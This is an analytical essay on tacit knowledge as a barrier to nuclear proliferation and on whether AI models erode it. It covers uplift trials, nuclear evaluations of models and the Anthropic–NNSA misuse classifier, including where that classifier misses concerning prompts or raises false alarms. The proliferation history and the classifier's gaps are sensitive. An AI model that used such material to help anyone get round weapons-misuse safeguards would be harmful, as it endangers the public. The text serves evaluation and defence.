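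James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, doubted, however, that just any three physicists would have succeeded. Livermore chose its researchers strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the laboratory's computers, and they recorded what they took to be possible security leaks around them, so they were not perfectly isolated.

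Above all, the team built nothing. It assumed that its imaginary country already had a reactor, processing plants, workshops and a staff of several hundred, and the report identified plutonium production as the main expense. A paper exercise cannot show whether workers could have made the parts, how many attempts they would have needed, or whether the organization would have lasted.

The exercise also had examiners who had designed real weapons, and they told Dobson and Selden that their design would have worked. A new nuclear state would have no such people to ask. It would have to trust its own calculations or risk a test, and either choice would require the kind of judgment that Dobson and Selden got from their examiners.

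### Centrifuge programmes that started with documents

Enrichment is a better case for studying how tacit knowledge affects sensitive technology, because several states began with similar documents and got very different results. Most of these documents come from the European plans that Khan took to Pakistan and later sold.

Montgomery notes that those plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and that they described a design its owners had already abandoned. They also did not explain the designers' choices. Some of what Pakistan lacked was therefore accidental tacit knowledge, which one of the original engineers could have quickly supplied.

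Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme in 1987, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, but made little headway until several disaffected German engineers helped. It then built a modified version of an old European design.

| State | What it started with | How far it got | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Incomplete European plans | Took about six years to complete the design, and later produced weapons material | Rivalry between its uranium and plutonium programmes, and little oversight of Khan |
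| Iran | Plans and parts from Khan | Recognised that the design was poor, but did not test a centrifuge of a new design until 2009 | Slow to make its own parts |
| Libya | Plans and parts from Khan | Gave up without a working plant | Few trained staff, weak industry and uncertain motives |
| North Korea | A better design from Khan | Was probably making its own parts by 2009 | Moved quickly to domestic production |
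| Iraq | A European design, with help from German engineers | Built a working version, but had no large plant by 1991 | Plenty of money, but too few skilled people |

Documents alone do not explain why some of A. Q. Khan's customers got further than others. Khan said that Libya and Iran both lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how to use what he sold them. North Korea did best of his customers, and its workers gained the experience that the others kept trying to buy by making the parts themselves.

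Iraq is the most direct evidence of the value of people, because the same programme went from failure to progress when the engineers arrived. But engineers can bring drawings as well as skill, and it is unclear from this case how much each contributed.

Iraq also collected the published literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat its weapons programme as a test of whether purchased equipment can replace skill, and conclude that it can't completely. By 1991 the programme was about fifteen years old and still had no weapon. Lack of skill doesn't explain all of that time, because an Israeli air raid destroyed a reactor in 1981 and delayed the programme by years.

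The comparison covers only five states, and they differed in many ways besides skill. Iran faced sabotage and export controls. Libya may have wanted a programme mainly to bargain with, in which case a lack of effort could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

### Kemp's case that the barrier has gone

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later led the *Science* article on HALEU, thinks policymakers overrate all these obstacles. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now develop a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He supports this with the history of about twenty national programmes and with formerly secret studies by the American and British governments.

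In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that his study also included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He says the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s because the machine stayed the same while ordinary engineering improved, so tools that were once state of the art became commonplace.

Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports a finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", resources that many developing countries could now match.

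This partly agrees with the tacit knowledge argument, though it appears to contradict it directly. A team that develops its own simple machine acquires the necessary skill by building and breaking prototypes, whereas a team that copies somebody else's complicated machine has to recover skill held by people it has never met. Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimates of six years for Pakistan's copied design and two for simple home-grown ones. On that evidence, tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle to copying a complicated machine but only a modest one to developing a simple machine.

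Montgomery argues that foreign designs can delay a programme. This is a fair reply to people who fear stolen blueprints, but it doesn't rebut Kemp's argument that a state can do without foreign designs.

A better reply is that Kemp's examples of states that developed centrifuges independently include Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries. A small team in Sweden could rely on local machinists, suppliers and universities that were not counted as part of the programme. A team of the same size would have a harder job in a country without them. Kemp answers that industrial ability has spread a great deal since then, which is true, but it has spread unevenly.

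The two-year average also measures only how long it took to develop a machine, whereas a weapons programme needs a plant with many machines that run reliably for a long time. Iraq developed a working centrifuge but not a plant.

Kemp would keep export controls because he thinks they still slow the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a weapon. But he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states want weapons. Physics Today's *Constraining potential bomb builders* similarly argues that a determined state will find the tacit and explicit knowledge it needs. It proposes tracking how that knowledge spreads, because trying to stop it is unlikely to work.

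### Management as the limit

Even Kemp accepts one barrier, which is that a state has to know how to run a research and development programme. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed partly because their political and bureaucratic institutions could not run one.

Hymans sees leaders' treatment of their scientists as the main limit. His work on Yugoslavia concerned scientists who left or objected. His 2012 book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, argues more broadly that weapons programmes succeed when leaders respect their scientists' professional independence and fail when leaders interfere. A ruler who can dismiss anyone at will tends to get optimistic reports, and engineers who are afraid to admit a failed test can't learn from it.

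Montgomery cites research finding that regimes built around one leader's personal power have pursued nuclear weapons more often than others but succeeded less often, with military regimes as an exception. By contrast, the army put the American wartime programme under General Leslie Groves, who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon and knew how to coordinate a huge project.

Good management is partly tacit knowledge, such as Groves's experience, which was not in a manual. But bad management can also waste skill that a country already has, and more knowledge would not have stopped a dictator from intimidating his engineers. Hymans and the tacit knowledge school predict many of the same delays for different reasons, and the historical cases rarely show which explanation is right. The difference matters for policy because a state can hire a skilled engineer much more easily than it can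 change how it is governed.

### Which stages tacit knowledge has slowed

The evidence that tacit knowledge limited past programmes is weakest for basic design on paper. Three capable newcomers completed such a design in the 1960s, and the British and Soviet teams had most of their trouble with practical engineering. Designers' testimony about the judgment needed to refine an advanced weapon is persuasive, but a state seeking its first weapon does not need to do that refinement.

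The need for tacit knowledge has slowed manufacturing much more. The Soviet, British and Pakistani programmes all had good information but still spent years learning to make things. Some of the delays had other causes, so the evidence supports a substantial effect but does not establish its size.

In enrichment, how much tacit knowledge limits a state depends on what it attempts. Copying an advanced machine has been slow, especially without help from people who had built one, while countries with a reasonable industrial base have developed simple machines fairly quickly. Less is known about the step from one machine to a plant, although Iraq's experience suggests that a shortage of skilled people limits that step too.

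Reprocessing has been studied far less. India built its own plant before 1974, and the basic chemistry has been public for decades, which suggests that tacit knowledge did not stop a country with a sizeable nuclear establishment. None of the studies above compares reprocessing programmes as Kemp compares centrifuge programmes, so his conclusions cannot be assumed to apply to the plutonium route.

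The record shows no case, at any stage, in which a lack of tacit knowledge permanently stopped a determined and competently run state. Dennis seems about right that a programme without this knowledge is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He points out that the delay is valuable because it gives other governments time to notice the programme and respond.

### How much reactor builders' skill carries over

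Reactor construction also depends on tacit knowledge, and countries that stop building reactors lose some of it. France had one of the world's most experienced nuclear industries when it began building Flamanville 3 in 2007, but it had not started a new reactor at home for well over a decade. Flamanville 3 was due in 2012 and reached the grid at the end of 2024. In a review for the reactor's owner, EDF, the former car executive Jean-Martin Folz blamed a loss of skills, among other things. Faulty welds caused some of the worst delays. In the United States, which had built almost no reactors for decades, two new ones at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late.

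Lost skill was only part of the trouble. Both projects also used new designs, and the builders started before finishing the detailed engineering. But the builders had full drawings of earlier reactors, experienced regulators and plenty of money, and they still had to relearn how to build.

Much of what those workers relearned has little to do with enrichment. Pouring a reactor's foundations and welding its pipework do not teach anyone to make centrifuges, which are small, precise machines produced in large numbers. Reactor construction overlaps more with reprocessing, since both kinds of plant need heavy shielding, reliable welds and strict quality control, but it would not teach a construction crew the chemistry of reprocessing.

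Other parts of a civil programme teach skills that are more relevant to weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi regard nuclear power as the most important source of such skills outside weapons programmes, because it gives people experience of handling nuclear materials and predicting how neutrons behave. They note that foreign cooperation on nuclear power made South Africa's engineers more competent, although it did not directly help the country's weapons programme. According to Dennis, India and Israel seem to have applied some knowledge from civil work to weapons.

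Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new nuclear states get their workforce if they are not hiring former Soviet weapons scientists. Civil laboratories and fuel plants are a likely source, more so than power stations. Operators of an ordinary power reactor receive finished fuel and send it to storage after use, and may never handle nuclear material outside a sealed rod. Staff at a research laboratory that examines used fuel do handle unsealed material, and their skills are much closer to those needed for reprocessing.

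Management may be the most transferable skill from a civil reactor programme to a weapons programme, although it is the least specific to nuclear work. A country that has learned to build reactors on time has people who can coordinate hundreds of suppliers, find mistakes early and tell their superiors bad news. Kemp and Hymans think failed weapons programmes lacked these abilities, and no control list covers them.

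## Whether AI weakens the tacit knowledge limit

A shortage of skill has delayed past weapons programmes by years, giving other governments time to notice them. An AI system that supplied some of the missing skill would shorten that delay. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) think large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may soon stand in for some of the skilled people a state has needed to design a bomb and hide the work. Montgomery expects AI and other new technologies to make little net difference.

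People who disagree about whether AI weakens the tacit knowledge limit are partly talking about different things. Tacit knowledge includes bodily skill, judgment, knowledge spread across an organization, and facts that nobody bothered to write down. AI could replace some of these much more easily than others.

### Writing down what was unwritten

The easiest tacit knowledge for AI to replace is knowledge that could have been written down but wasn't. For example, the enrichment plans that Khan took to Pakistan did not explain the designers' choices. A model trained on a lot of engineering text can often suggest a likely reason for a choice or detect that two documents disagree. It can also turn interviews, logbooks and old emails into a manual, which few organizations find time to do.

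Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, asked AI developers and nuclear security experts how AI might help criminals who target nuclear sites. Most worried mainly about models drawing useful conclusions from huge amounts of scattered detail. Some pointed out that computers could sift large amounts of data before the latest models, so they were unsure how much the new ones add.

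A model can write down only what people tell it or what the records contain, so it is most useful to an established nuclear organization, which has experienced staff and decades of files. A newcomer has neither, and a model's guess about another country's design is unconfirmed until someone tests it.

### Answering questions during the work

Unlike a drawing, an AI system can answer follow-up questions. An engineer can describe a fault, get a list of possible causes, check one and report back. This could replace some of a senior colleague's judgment and might also help the engineer learn faster.

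But the model's advice can draw only on what the engineer reports about the work, and a beginner may leave out the one detail that matters. An experienced visitor to the workshop can notice such a detail even if nobody thought to mention it.

Beginners also struggle to tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and risks, lists "a tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch" among its weaknesses in chemical and biological work. A team that has an expert can cope with that, but a team using the model because it lacks one may not. Mistakes also matter more when each failed attempt uses up scarce material or months of work.

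### Simulation instead of trials

Engineers develop much of their judgment by trying things and seeing them fail. Allison and Herzog argue that computers can increasingly do calculations and check designs that once took large teams or full-scale tests, often with software that anyone can download or buy. If AI agents set up the software, a small team could run far more virtual trials than the early programmes could, and learn which of its assumptions matter.

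Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before their release, the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Electronics is a favourable field for AI design, though, because its simulators are well tested, its parts are standard, and a designer can cheaply build a second version if the first fails.

A new nuclear programme has few of these advantages. It has no record of how its simulations compare with real results from its own materials and workshops, so its engineers cannot easily tell when to trust the simulations. Designers also learn little from a simulated machine about running a whole plant for years, with worn parts and tired operators.

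### Automated manufacture

Automation can replace manual skill, and computer-controlled tools already do much of what skilled machinists used to do by hand. 3D printing could go further because it makes a part directly from a digital file. Allison and Herzog think it could let a state make controlled parts domestically, in smaller and less conspicuous buildings.

Montgomery is much less impressed. Large parts are difficult and slow to make with 3D printers. Workers still do some of the steps before and after printing by hand, and engineers know less about how printed parts behave than about conventional ones. A factory that needs fewer machinists therefore needs people who understand printing. Montgomery expects advanced nuclear states to benefit more than newcomers, and cites research that found no evidence that 3D printing had made weapons of mass destruction more likely to spread.

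Anyone printing the machines would also have to obtain the equipment and raw materials. Governments control some of the powders that printers use, and an unusual order can reveal what a buyer is doing. Printing the machines would not hide the plant either. Montgomery points out that an enrichment plant full of printed machines would give off as much heat as any other, and heat probably helped to reveal a secret site in North Korea.

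None of this produces nuclear material. But AI could reduce the time and the number of specialists a programme needs, and a programme with fewer specialists is easier to hide. Allison and Herzog try to model that last effect.

### Allison and Herzog's model

Their model is a race between technologies that help a state build weapons secretly and technologies that help others catch it. The first group includes AI, 3D printing and modelling software. The second includes satellites, sensors and programs that search trade records for suspicious purchases. Allison and Herzog measure the gap with a Relative Advantage Index:

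RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a proliferator's ability to evade detection in year t, and D(t) is the world's ability to detect it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. Allison and Herzog chose these values, which have no units, to reflect a general view among scholars that detectors currently have a meaningful lead.

P grows along a logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and then flattens. Its ceiling is 120, because no design tool can remove the limits of materials and physics. D rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the ordinary case, D gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a "moonshot" case, governments invest early and heavily, and D gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

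The three AI scenarios differ in how fast P grows. In "Limited AI", P would double every 36 months if it had no ceiling, roughly the pace at which 3D printing and commercial satellite images have spread. In "Disruptive AI", the doubling time is 25 months, based partly on the interval between two generations of OpenAI's models. In "Transformative AI", it is seven months, the rate at which some AI abilities have been doubling.

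#### Working through the slowest scenario

For Limited AI, the curve is

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

This gives a P of 20 at the start and about 46 in year 5, when D is 55. P reaches 55 after about 6.3 years, when e^(−0.23t) falls to 0.236. From then on the proliferator is ahead. By year 10, P is about 80 and D is 59, so the index has risen from −30 to about +21.

The next step turns the gap into a chance of detection:

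Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

(An earlier equation in the article has a sign reversed, but the published results fit this one.) Detection is almost certain at −30, 55 percent likely when the two sides are level, and barely above 10 percent likely at +21. The probability never falls below 10 percent, because Allison and Herzog assume that even a very well-hidden programme might be exposed.

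They then assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. They get this figure by supposing that about ten states have complete knowledge of the fuel cycle but no weapons, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme. As a check, they count two new secret programmes discovered between 1991 and 2024, which gives a similar rate of 0.06 a year.

Multiplying 0.05 by the chance of escaping detection and adding up the results over ten years gives 0.17 expected undetected attempts, almost all of them in the second half of the decade. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16 percent.

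Allison and Herzog also run a version with "opportunism", in which more states try to proliferate once hiding becomes easy. The rate of attempts rises steeply as the proliferator's lead approaches and passes 40 points, up to four times the original rate. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

| Scenario in Allison and Herzog | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot detection, with opportunism |
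|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slow scenario and does almost nothing in the fast one, unless there is opportunism. This is because, in the equations, P overtakes D after about 13 months with seven-month doubling, and the first moonshot upgrade postpones that by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that if progress is that fast, governments would gain more by controlling the technology itself, for example by restricting access to model weights, or by reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. They also find that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size does.

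#### How much weight the results can bear

Allison and Herzog call the index a "heuristic framework" and say they do not intend it to predict anything. They assumed the starting values, the ceiling and the size of the upgrades. They describe the settings for opportunism as based on "plausibility rather than precedent", and raising the strength of that effect from 1 to 5 on their scale more than doubles the risk. A figure such as 76 percent is therefore a result of their assumptions, not a measurement.

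Some of the results follow from the limits the model sets on P and D. P can rise to 120, while D stops at 59 in the ordinary case and 82 in the moonshot case, so the proliferator eventually wins in every scenario unless governments keep adding upgrades that the model leaves out. Even in the most reassuring scenario, P would pass 82 about four months after the ten-year period ends. The 0.3 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the ten-year cutoff.

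One reported sensitivity result also looks wrong. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their formula, this change would cut the largest possible share of attempts that escape detection from 90 to 85 percent, a reduction of about a twentieth.

The more serious problem is that P is defined as the ability to evade detection, but its growth rate in the fastest scenario comes from progress in AI. A model that can do twice as much work does not make an enrichment plant twice as easy to hide. The Limited AI scenario does need updating, because it assumes that models level off at about the standard of a capable graduate student. That assumption has already failed, since Anthropic reports that its newest models have solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But this does not mean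 that P is growing at one of the faster rates.

The model has no equation that represents an AI system replacing a skilled person. It counts attempts that nobody detects, whether or not they ever produce a weapon. A secret programme as unsuccessful as Libya's would count in full if it stayed hidden. The results show how serious it might be if AI made secret programmes much easier, but they are not evidence that AI does so.

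### Whether states could absorb the help

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages. People first gain access to it (diffusion), then put it into regular use (adoption), then reorganize their existing systems around it (integration). Finally, other governments react and try to limit the effects (stabilization). Most worries about AI concern the first stage, and Montgomery thinks technologies usually disappoint in the later ones.

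A lack of skill and suitable industry held back Khan's customers. A weapons programme built around one method can also find it hard to switch to another. Other governments respond too, as they did by tightening export controls after Khan's network was exposed. Montgomery expects a similar response if AI makes proliferation easier, and he thinks AI may at first be more useful for detecting secret programmes than for running them. He is cautious even about detection, because some attempts to find weapons activity in news articles with machine learning missed cases that experts already knew about.

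Allison and Herzog reply that his historical cases concern specialised hardware, whereas commercial AI is widespread. A government does not need a special programme to learn to use it, because many of its citizens already use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military drone force. They also point out that when companies improve general-purpose models for commercial reasons, the models get better at all kinds of science, including the parts that matter for weapons.

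This is a good answer to the claim that states would struggle to adopt AI, but a weaker one to the claim that they would struggle to adopt nuclear technology with AI's help. The drone racers already knew how to fly small drones, which was the main skill the army needed. Using a chatbot every day teaches someone to ask for advice, but not to make precise parts or run a chemical plant.

But AI does threaten another part of Montgomery's argument, which is that foreign designs are a poor fit for the recipient's industry. An AI system can revise its advice to fit the tools, materials and people that a user describes, so a state might avoid getting stuck with a design it cannot build. AI could also help a state develop the simple home-grown machines that Kemp considers the faster route.

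The organizational problems would remain. An engineer who is afraid to admit a failed test to a superior has the same reason to keep it out of a shared AI system's records. A leader who wants good news can ignore a model's warning as easily as an employee's. AI might reduce the number of people who have to work well together, but nobody has shown by how much.

The relative importance of knowledge and nuclear material as obstacles also differs between terrorists and states. Lackner and Kara report that experts generally consider access to nuclear material, rather than knowledge, the main obstacle for a group without state backing. Replacing tacit knowledge would not remove that obstacle.

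### What nuclear tests of AI models measure

AI developers and the US government have tested models on nuclear topics, and these tests ought to be better evidence than historical analogy. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, November 2024) reported on a joint effort by Anthropic and the government. The month before, President Biden had told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Anthropic explains that a private company can't easily judge nuclear risks alone because so much of the relevant information is secret, and it has continued to work with NNSA on these assessments.

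Assessors in classified tests know which answers are right, but they cannot publish sensitive questions, or explain exactly what a model got right, without revealing some of what they are protecting. Outsiders therefore mostly have to take their conclusions on trust.

A company working only with public information can publish more, but it learns less. For example, OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, describes what the tests contained. OpenAI asked the model 222 multiple-choice questions on subjects including reactor physics, enrichment, detection, theft of material and weapons physics. The version with safeguards did 20 percent better than GPT-4o, an earlier model. A second test had 87 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI described as requiring expert and tacit knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculations. Experts also held open-ended conversations with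 the model about steps in weapons development.

OpenAI concluded from this that the released version of o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It added that it was limited in what it could test, and that a full evaluation would need the Department of Energy's help. The conclusion was reasonable for o1, but that model is now two years old, and the result is very weak evidence about current models.

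These tests have design problems that better models don't solve. Knowledge that a test writer can put into a multiple-choice question is already explicit. Even if people usually learn it through experience, a correct answer doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner who doesn't yet know what to ask. Public questions also favour the material that models are most likely to have learned from. A high score shows that a model has learned the open literature, but not whether it could fill the gaps that secrecy creates.

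The 222 questions cover both sensitive and non-sensitive technology, so the overall score would rise if a model improved at reactor physics but not at enrichment. The score is therefore a poor measure of the danger from an AI system trained to help with reactors.

More recent system cards contain much more about biology. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a range of biological tests, though it also has a separate section on radiological and nuclear risks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic set out weapons thresholds for chemical and biological risks and a set of matching tests. Lackner and Kara suggest that AI developers discuss nuclear weapons less because the work seems to require both nuclear expertise and access to secrets.

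### What trials in biology suggest

The nearest experimental comparison comes from biology. In a controlled uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with an AI model and others without one. The difference in the groups' results is the uplift, the ability people gain from the model.

In 2025 Anthropic ran such a trial with Claude Opus 4, giving participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only ordinary internet resources averaged 25 percent, while those who could also use a version of the model without its usual safeguards averaged 63 percent. The groups were small, and participants only had to write a plan.

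In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate from the pooled results was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with a small reduction or with more than a doubling.

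Together, the two trials are consistent with the idea that AI helps more with explicit knowledge than with practical skill, but they don't prove it because they differed in their participants, tasks and models. Both also used models from 2025, and a weak result for those is poor evidence about current models.

Later exercises suggest that AI has become much more useful to trained people, though the exercises rely on estimates instead of a control group. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one in which participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 working days. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have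 finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described the model as highly capable at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis but poor at judging which technical details mattered, so a team could save two weeks of reading and still choose the wrong approach. Weapons designers said similar judgment took them years to learn.

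Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed about how useful it was. Anthropic reports that the biologists gave it a median uplift score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third scored it 0. With so few raters, a model's apparent usefulness can depend on who tests it.

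This may not apply to nuclear work. A biology student can practise at a laboratory bench with ordinary supplies and often learn within days whether an experiment has worked. Enrichment and reprocessing need specialised plants, controlled equipment and nuclear material, and a mistake may not show up for months. Good advice is less useful there because people have few chances to act on it. More of nuclear technology is also secret, so models may have learned less about the steps that matter most.

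Other differences point the opposite way. The Active Site trial tested beginners for a few months, while a state can hire engineers, give them years and let them learn how far to trust a model. The highest-rated report in the Mythos 5.2 exercise came from a team of bacteriophage experts. If AI helps competent teams most, a trial with beginners will underestimate how much it could help a state that already has a nuclear industry.

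### Testing whether reactor skill carries over

None of these tests measures whether making a model better at reactor engineering also makes it more useful for enrichment or reprocessing. Comparing a model with a copy given extra reactor training could mislead, because extra training in any demanding field might help. Researchers would therefore also need a copy given the same amount of training in another field, such as aircraft design.

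They would then test all three on reactor tasks, to confirm that the training had worked, and on sensitive tasks in a secure government facility. If the reactor copy did better than the aircraft copy on the sensitive tasks, reactor training would have added something beyond general engineering ability. If both copies improved equally, the gain would come from that general ability, and restricting reactor training would achieve little.

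Besides scoring each copy's answers to questions, the researchers would need to assign similar engineers at random to work with each copy or with no model, because a model can answer correctly without being able to help anyone use the answer. The researchers could measure practical skill safely by having the engineers carry out a harmless industrial process that demanded similar care and troubleshooting, for long enough that their mistakes appeared. Assessors with security clearance could publish the size of the differences between the groups while keeping the sensitive questions and answers secret.

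That would be expensive and would need both a company's models and a government's secrets. A much cheaper first step would be to report scores on reactor physics and enrichment separately. If a new model improved greatly at one and hardly at all at the other, that would be a reason to doubt that the two abilities always rise together.

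## How AI developers apply the distinction inside their models

A company that scored its model separately on reactor physics and enrichment would know what the model can do in each, but it would still have to decide which questions the model should answer. People ask chatbots how reactors work, what happens during a thyroid scan and whether a treaty lets Iran enrich uranium. A useful model answers all of these. It should refuse to help with weapons, and probably with detailed work on enrichment or reprocessing.

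AI providers make much the same distinction as licensing officers, who review finished documents. Providers, however, have to judge a conversation that is still going on, and a later question can change what an earlier one seems to have been for.

AI companies draw the line between sensitive and non-sensitive nuclear technology in a different place from export control lists. Export rules cover the detailed design of an ordinary power reactor, which an AI company would usually treat as harmless engineering. The rules exempt a published textbook chapter on enrichment, but a company may not want its model to coach a stranger through it. Export rules also depend heavily on where the information is going, while AI companies mostly try to work out what the user wants it for.

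Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes several layers of protection. The company's usage policy bans work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it trains its models to refuse harmful requests. For its more capable models, it adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read the conversation and can block an answer. The blocking classifiers in the report target chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic built a different classifier for nuclear weapons.

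### The Anthropic and NNSA classifier

NNSA and Anthropic began working together in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude models in a secure setting, and then the two organisations started building a tool to detect misuse. They announced the tool in August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as a way to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

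NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. They used the list to build a classifier, so they did not have to work out for themselves which details were dangerous.

NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial ones. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts from NNSA's examples, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

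In the published results, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. Anthropic calls these results preliminary and does not say whether it had already used the same prompts to tune the classifier, which would inflate the scores.

Every mistake was a missed concerning prompt, so the 3.8 percent of all prompts that the classifier got wrong must be the same prompts as the 5.2 percent of concerning ones it missed. This means about 73 percent of the 300 test prompts were concerning and roughly 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 80 right. Zero false positives is a good result for a test of this size, but the test is too small to show that false alarms are rare enough for a service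 with millions of users.

A bigger gap is that Anthropic has not said how the classifier treats questions about enrichment and reprocessing, or how many of the harmless test prompts were about the fuel cycle. NNSA's indicators separate weapons from energy, but enrichment and reprocessing belong to both. A weapons query is much easier to tell from a question about cancer treatment than from a reprocessing chemist's question. The 96 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier handles the distinction at the centre of the control lists.

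Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic as an experiment. Real conversations were more varied than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless.

The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This was a useful blind check, but an easy one to pass, because the testers were deliberately writing alarming prompts. Anthropic says the classifier performed well in use but gives no error rates for real traffic. The company could estimate what share of the flags were false alarms by reviewing them, but it would be far harder to estimate how much the classifier missed.

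Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar tools with NNSA. No other developer appears to have announced such a tool, and Anthropic does not appear to have published results for a later version of its own. In its Genesis Mission announcement, Anthropic lists the classifier's development among its past projects with the Department of Energy, so it is unclear whether the tool is still running.

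### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if nearly every conversation it checks is innocent. Suppose, in a hypothetical month, that a chatbot has a million conversations about nuclear topics and that 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of the other conversations would flag 95 real attempts and about 5,000 innocent conversations.

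| Type of conversation (invented numbers) | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor questions | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| Other harmless questions | 599,900 | about 3,000 |
| Real attempts to get weapons help | 100 | 95 |

The classifier flags about 21 reactor questions for every real attempt it catches. It correctly leaves 99.5 percent of harmless conversations unflagged, but fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. Catching every real attempt would add only five correct flags. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent would remove about 4,500 false alarms, but five out of six flags would still be wrong.

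A second check helps much more. If it cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the true hits, about 50 false alarms and 86 real attempts would be left, few enough for people to read. Anthropic's summarising system performs this kind of check. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes, because a second check that misreads the same conversations as the first adds little.

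The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. If it only sends the flagged conversation for review, the 2,000 people asking about reactors never notice. If it blocks the answer, some of them will take their work to a less careful provider. A company could therefore reasonably review many conversations and block very few.

Fuel-cycle engineers and safeguards inspectors would also probably trigger more false alarms than most people, because their questions fall closer to the line. Anthropic already deals with this problem in biology by vetting users and exempting some from its blocking classifiers. As of February 2026, one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Reactor companies and national laboratories would be natural candidates for a nuclear version, since export rules already require them to know which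 employees may see which information.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many real attempts at nuclear misuse there are. Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biology and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. The report covers selected notable cases and does not count attempts, so it is only weak evidence that nuclear misuse is rare.

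### How company frameworks rank nuclear risk

Many leading AI developers publish frameworks describing which model abilities would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve of these frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how they treat nuclear risk.

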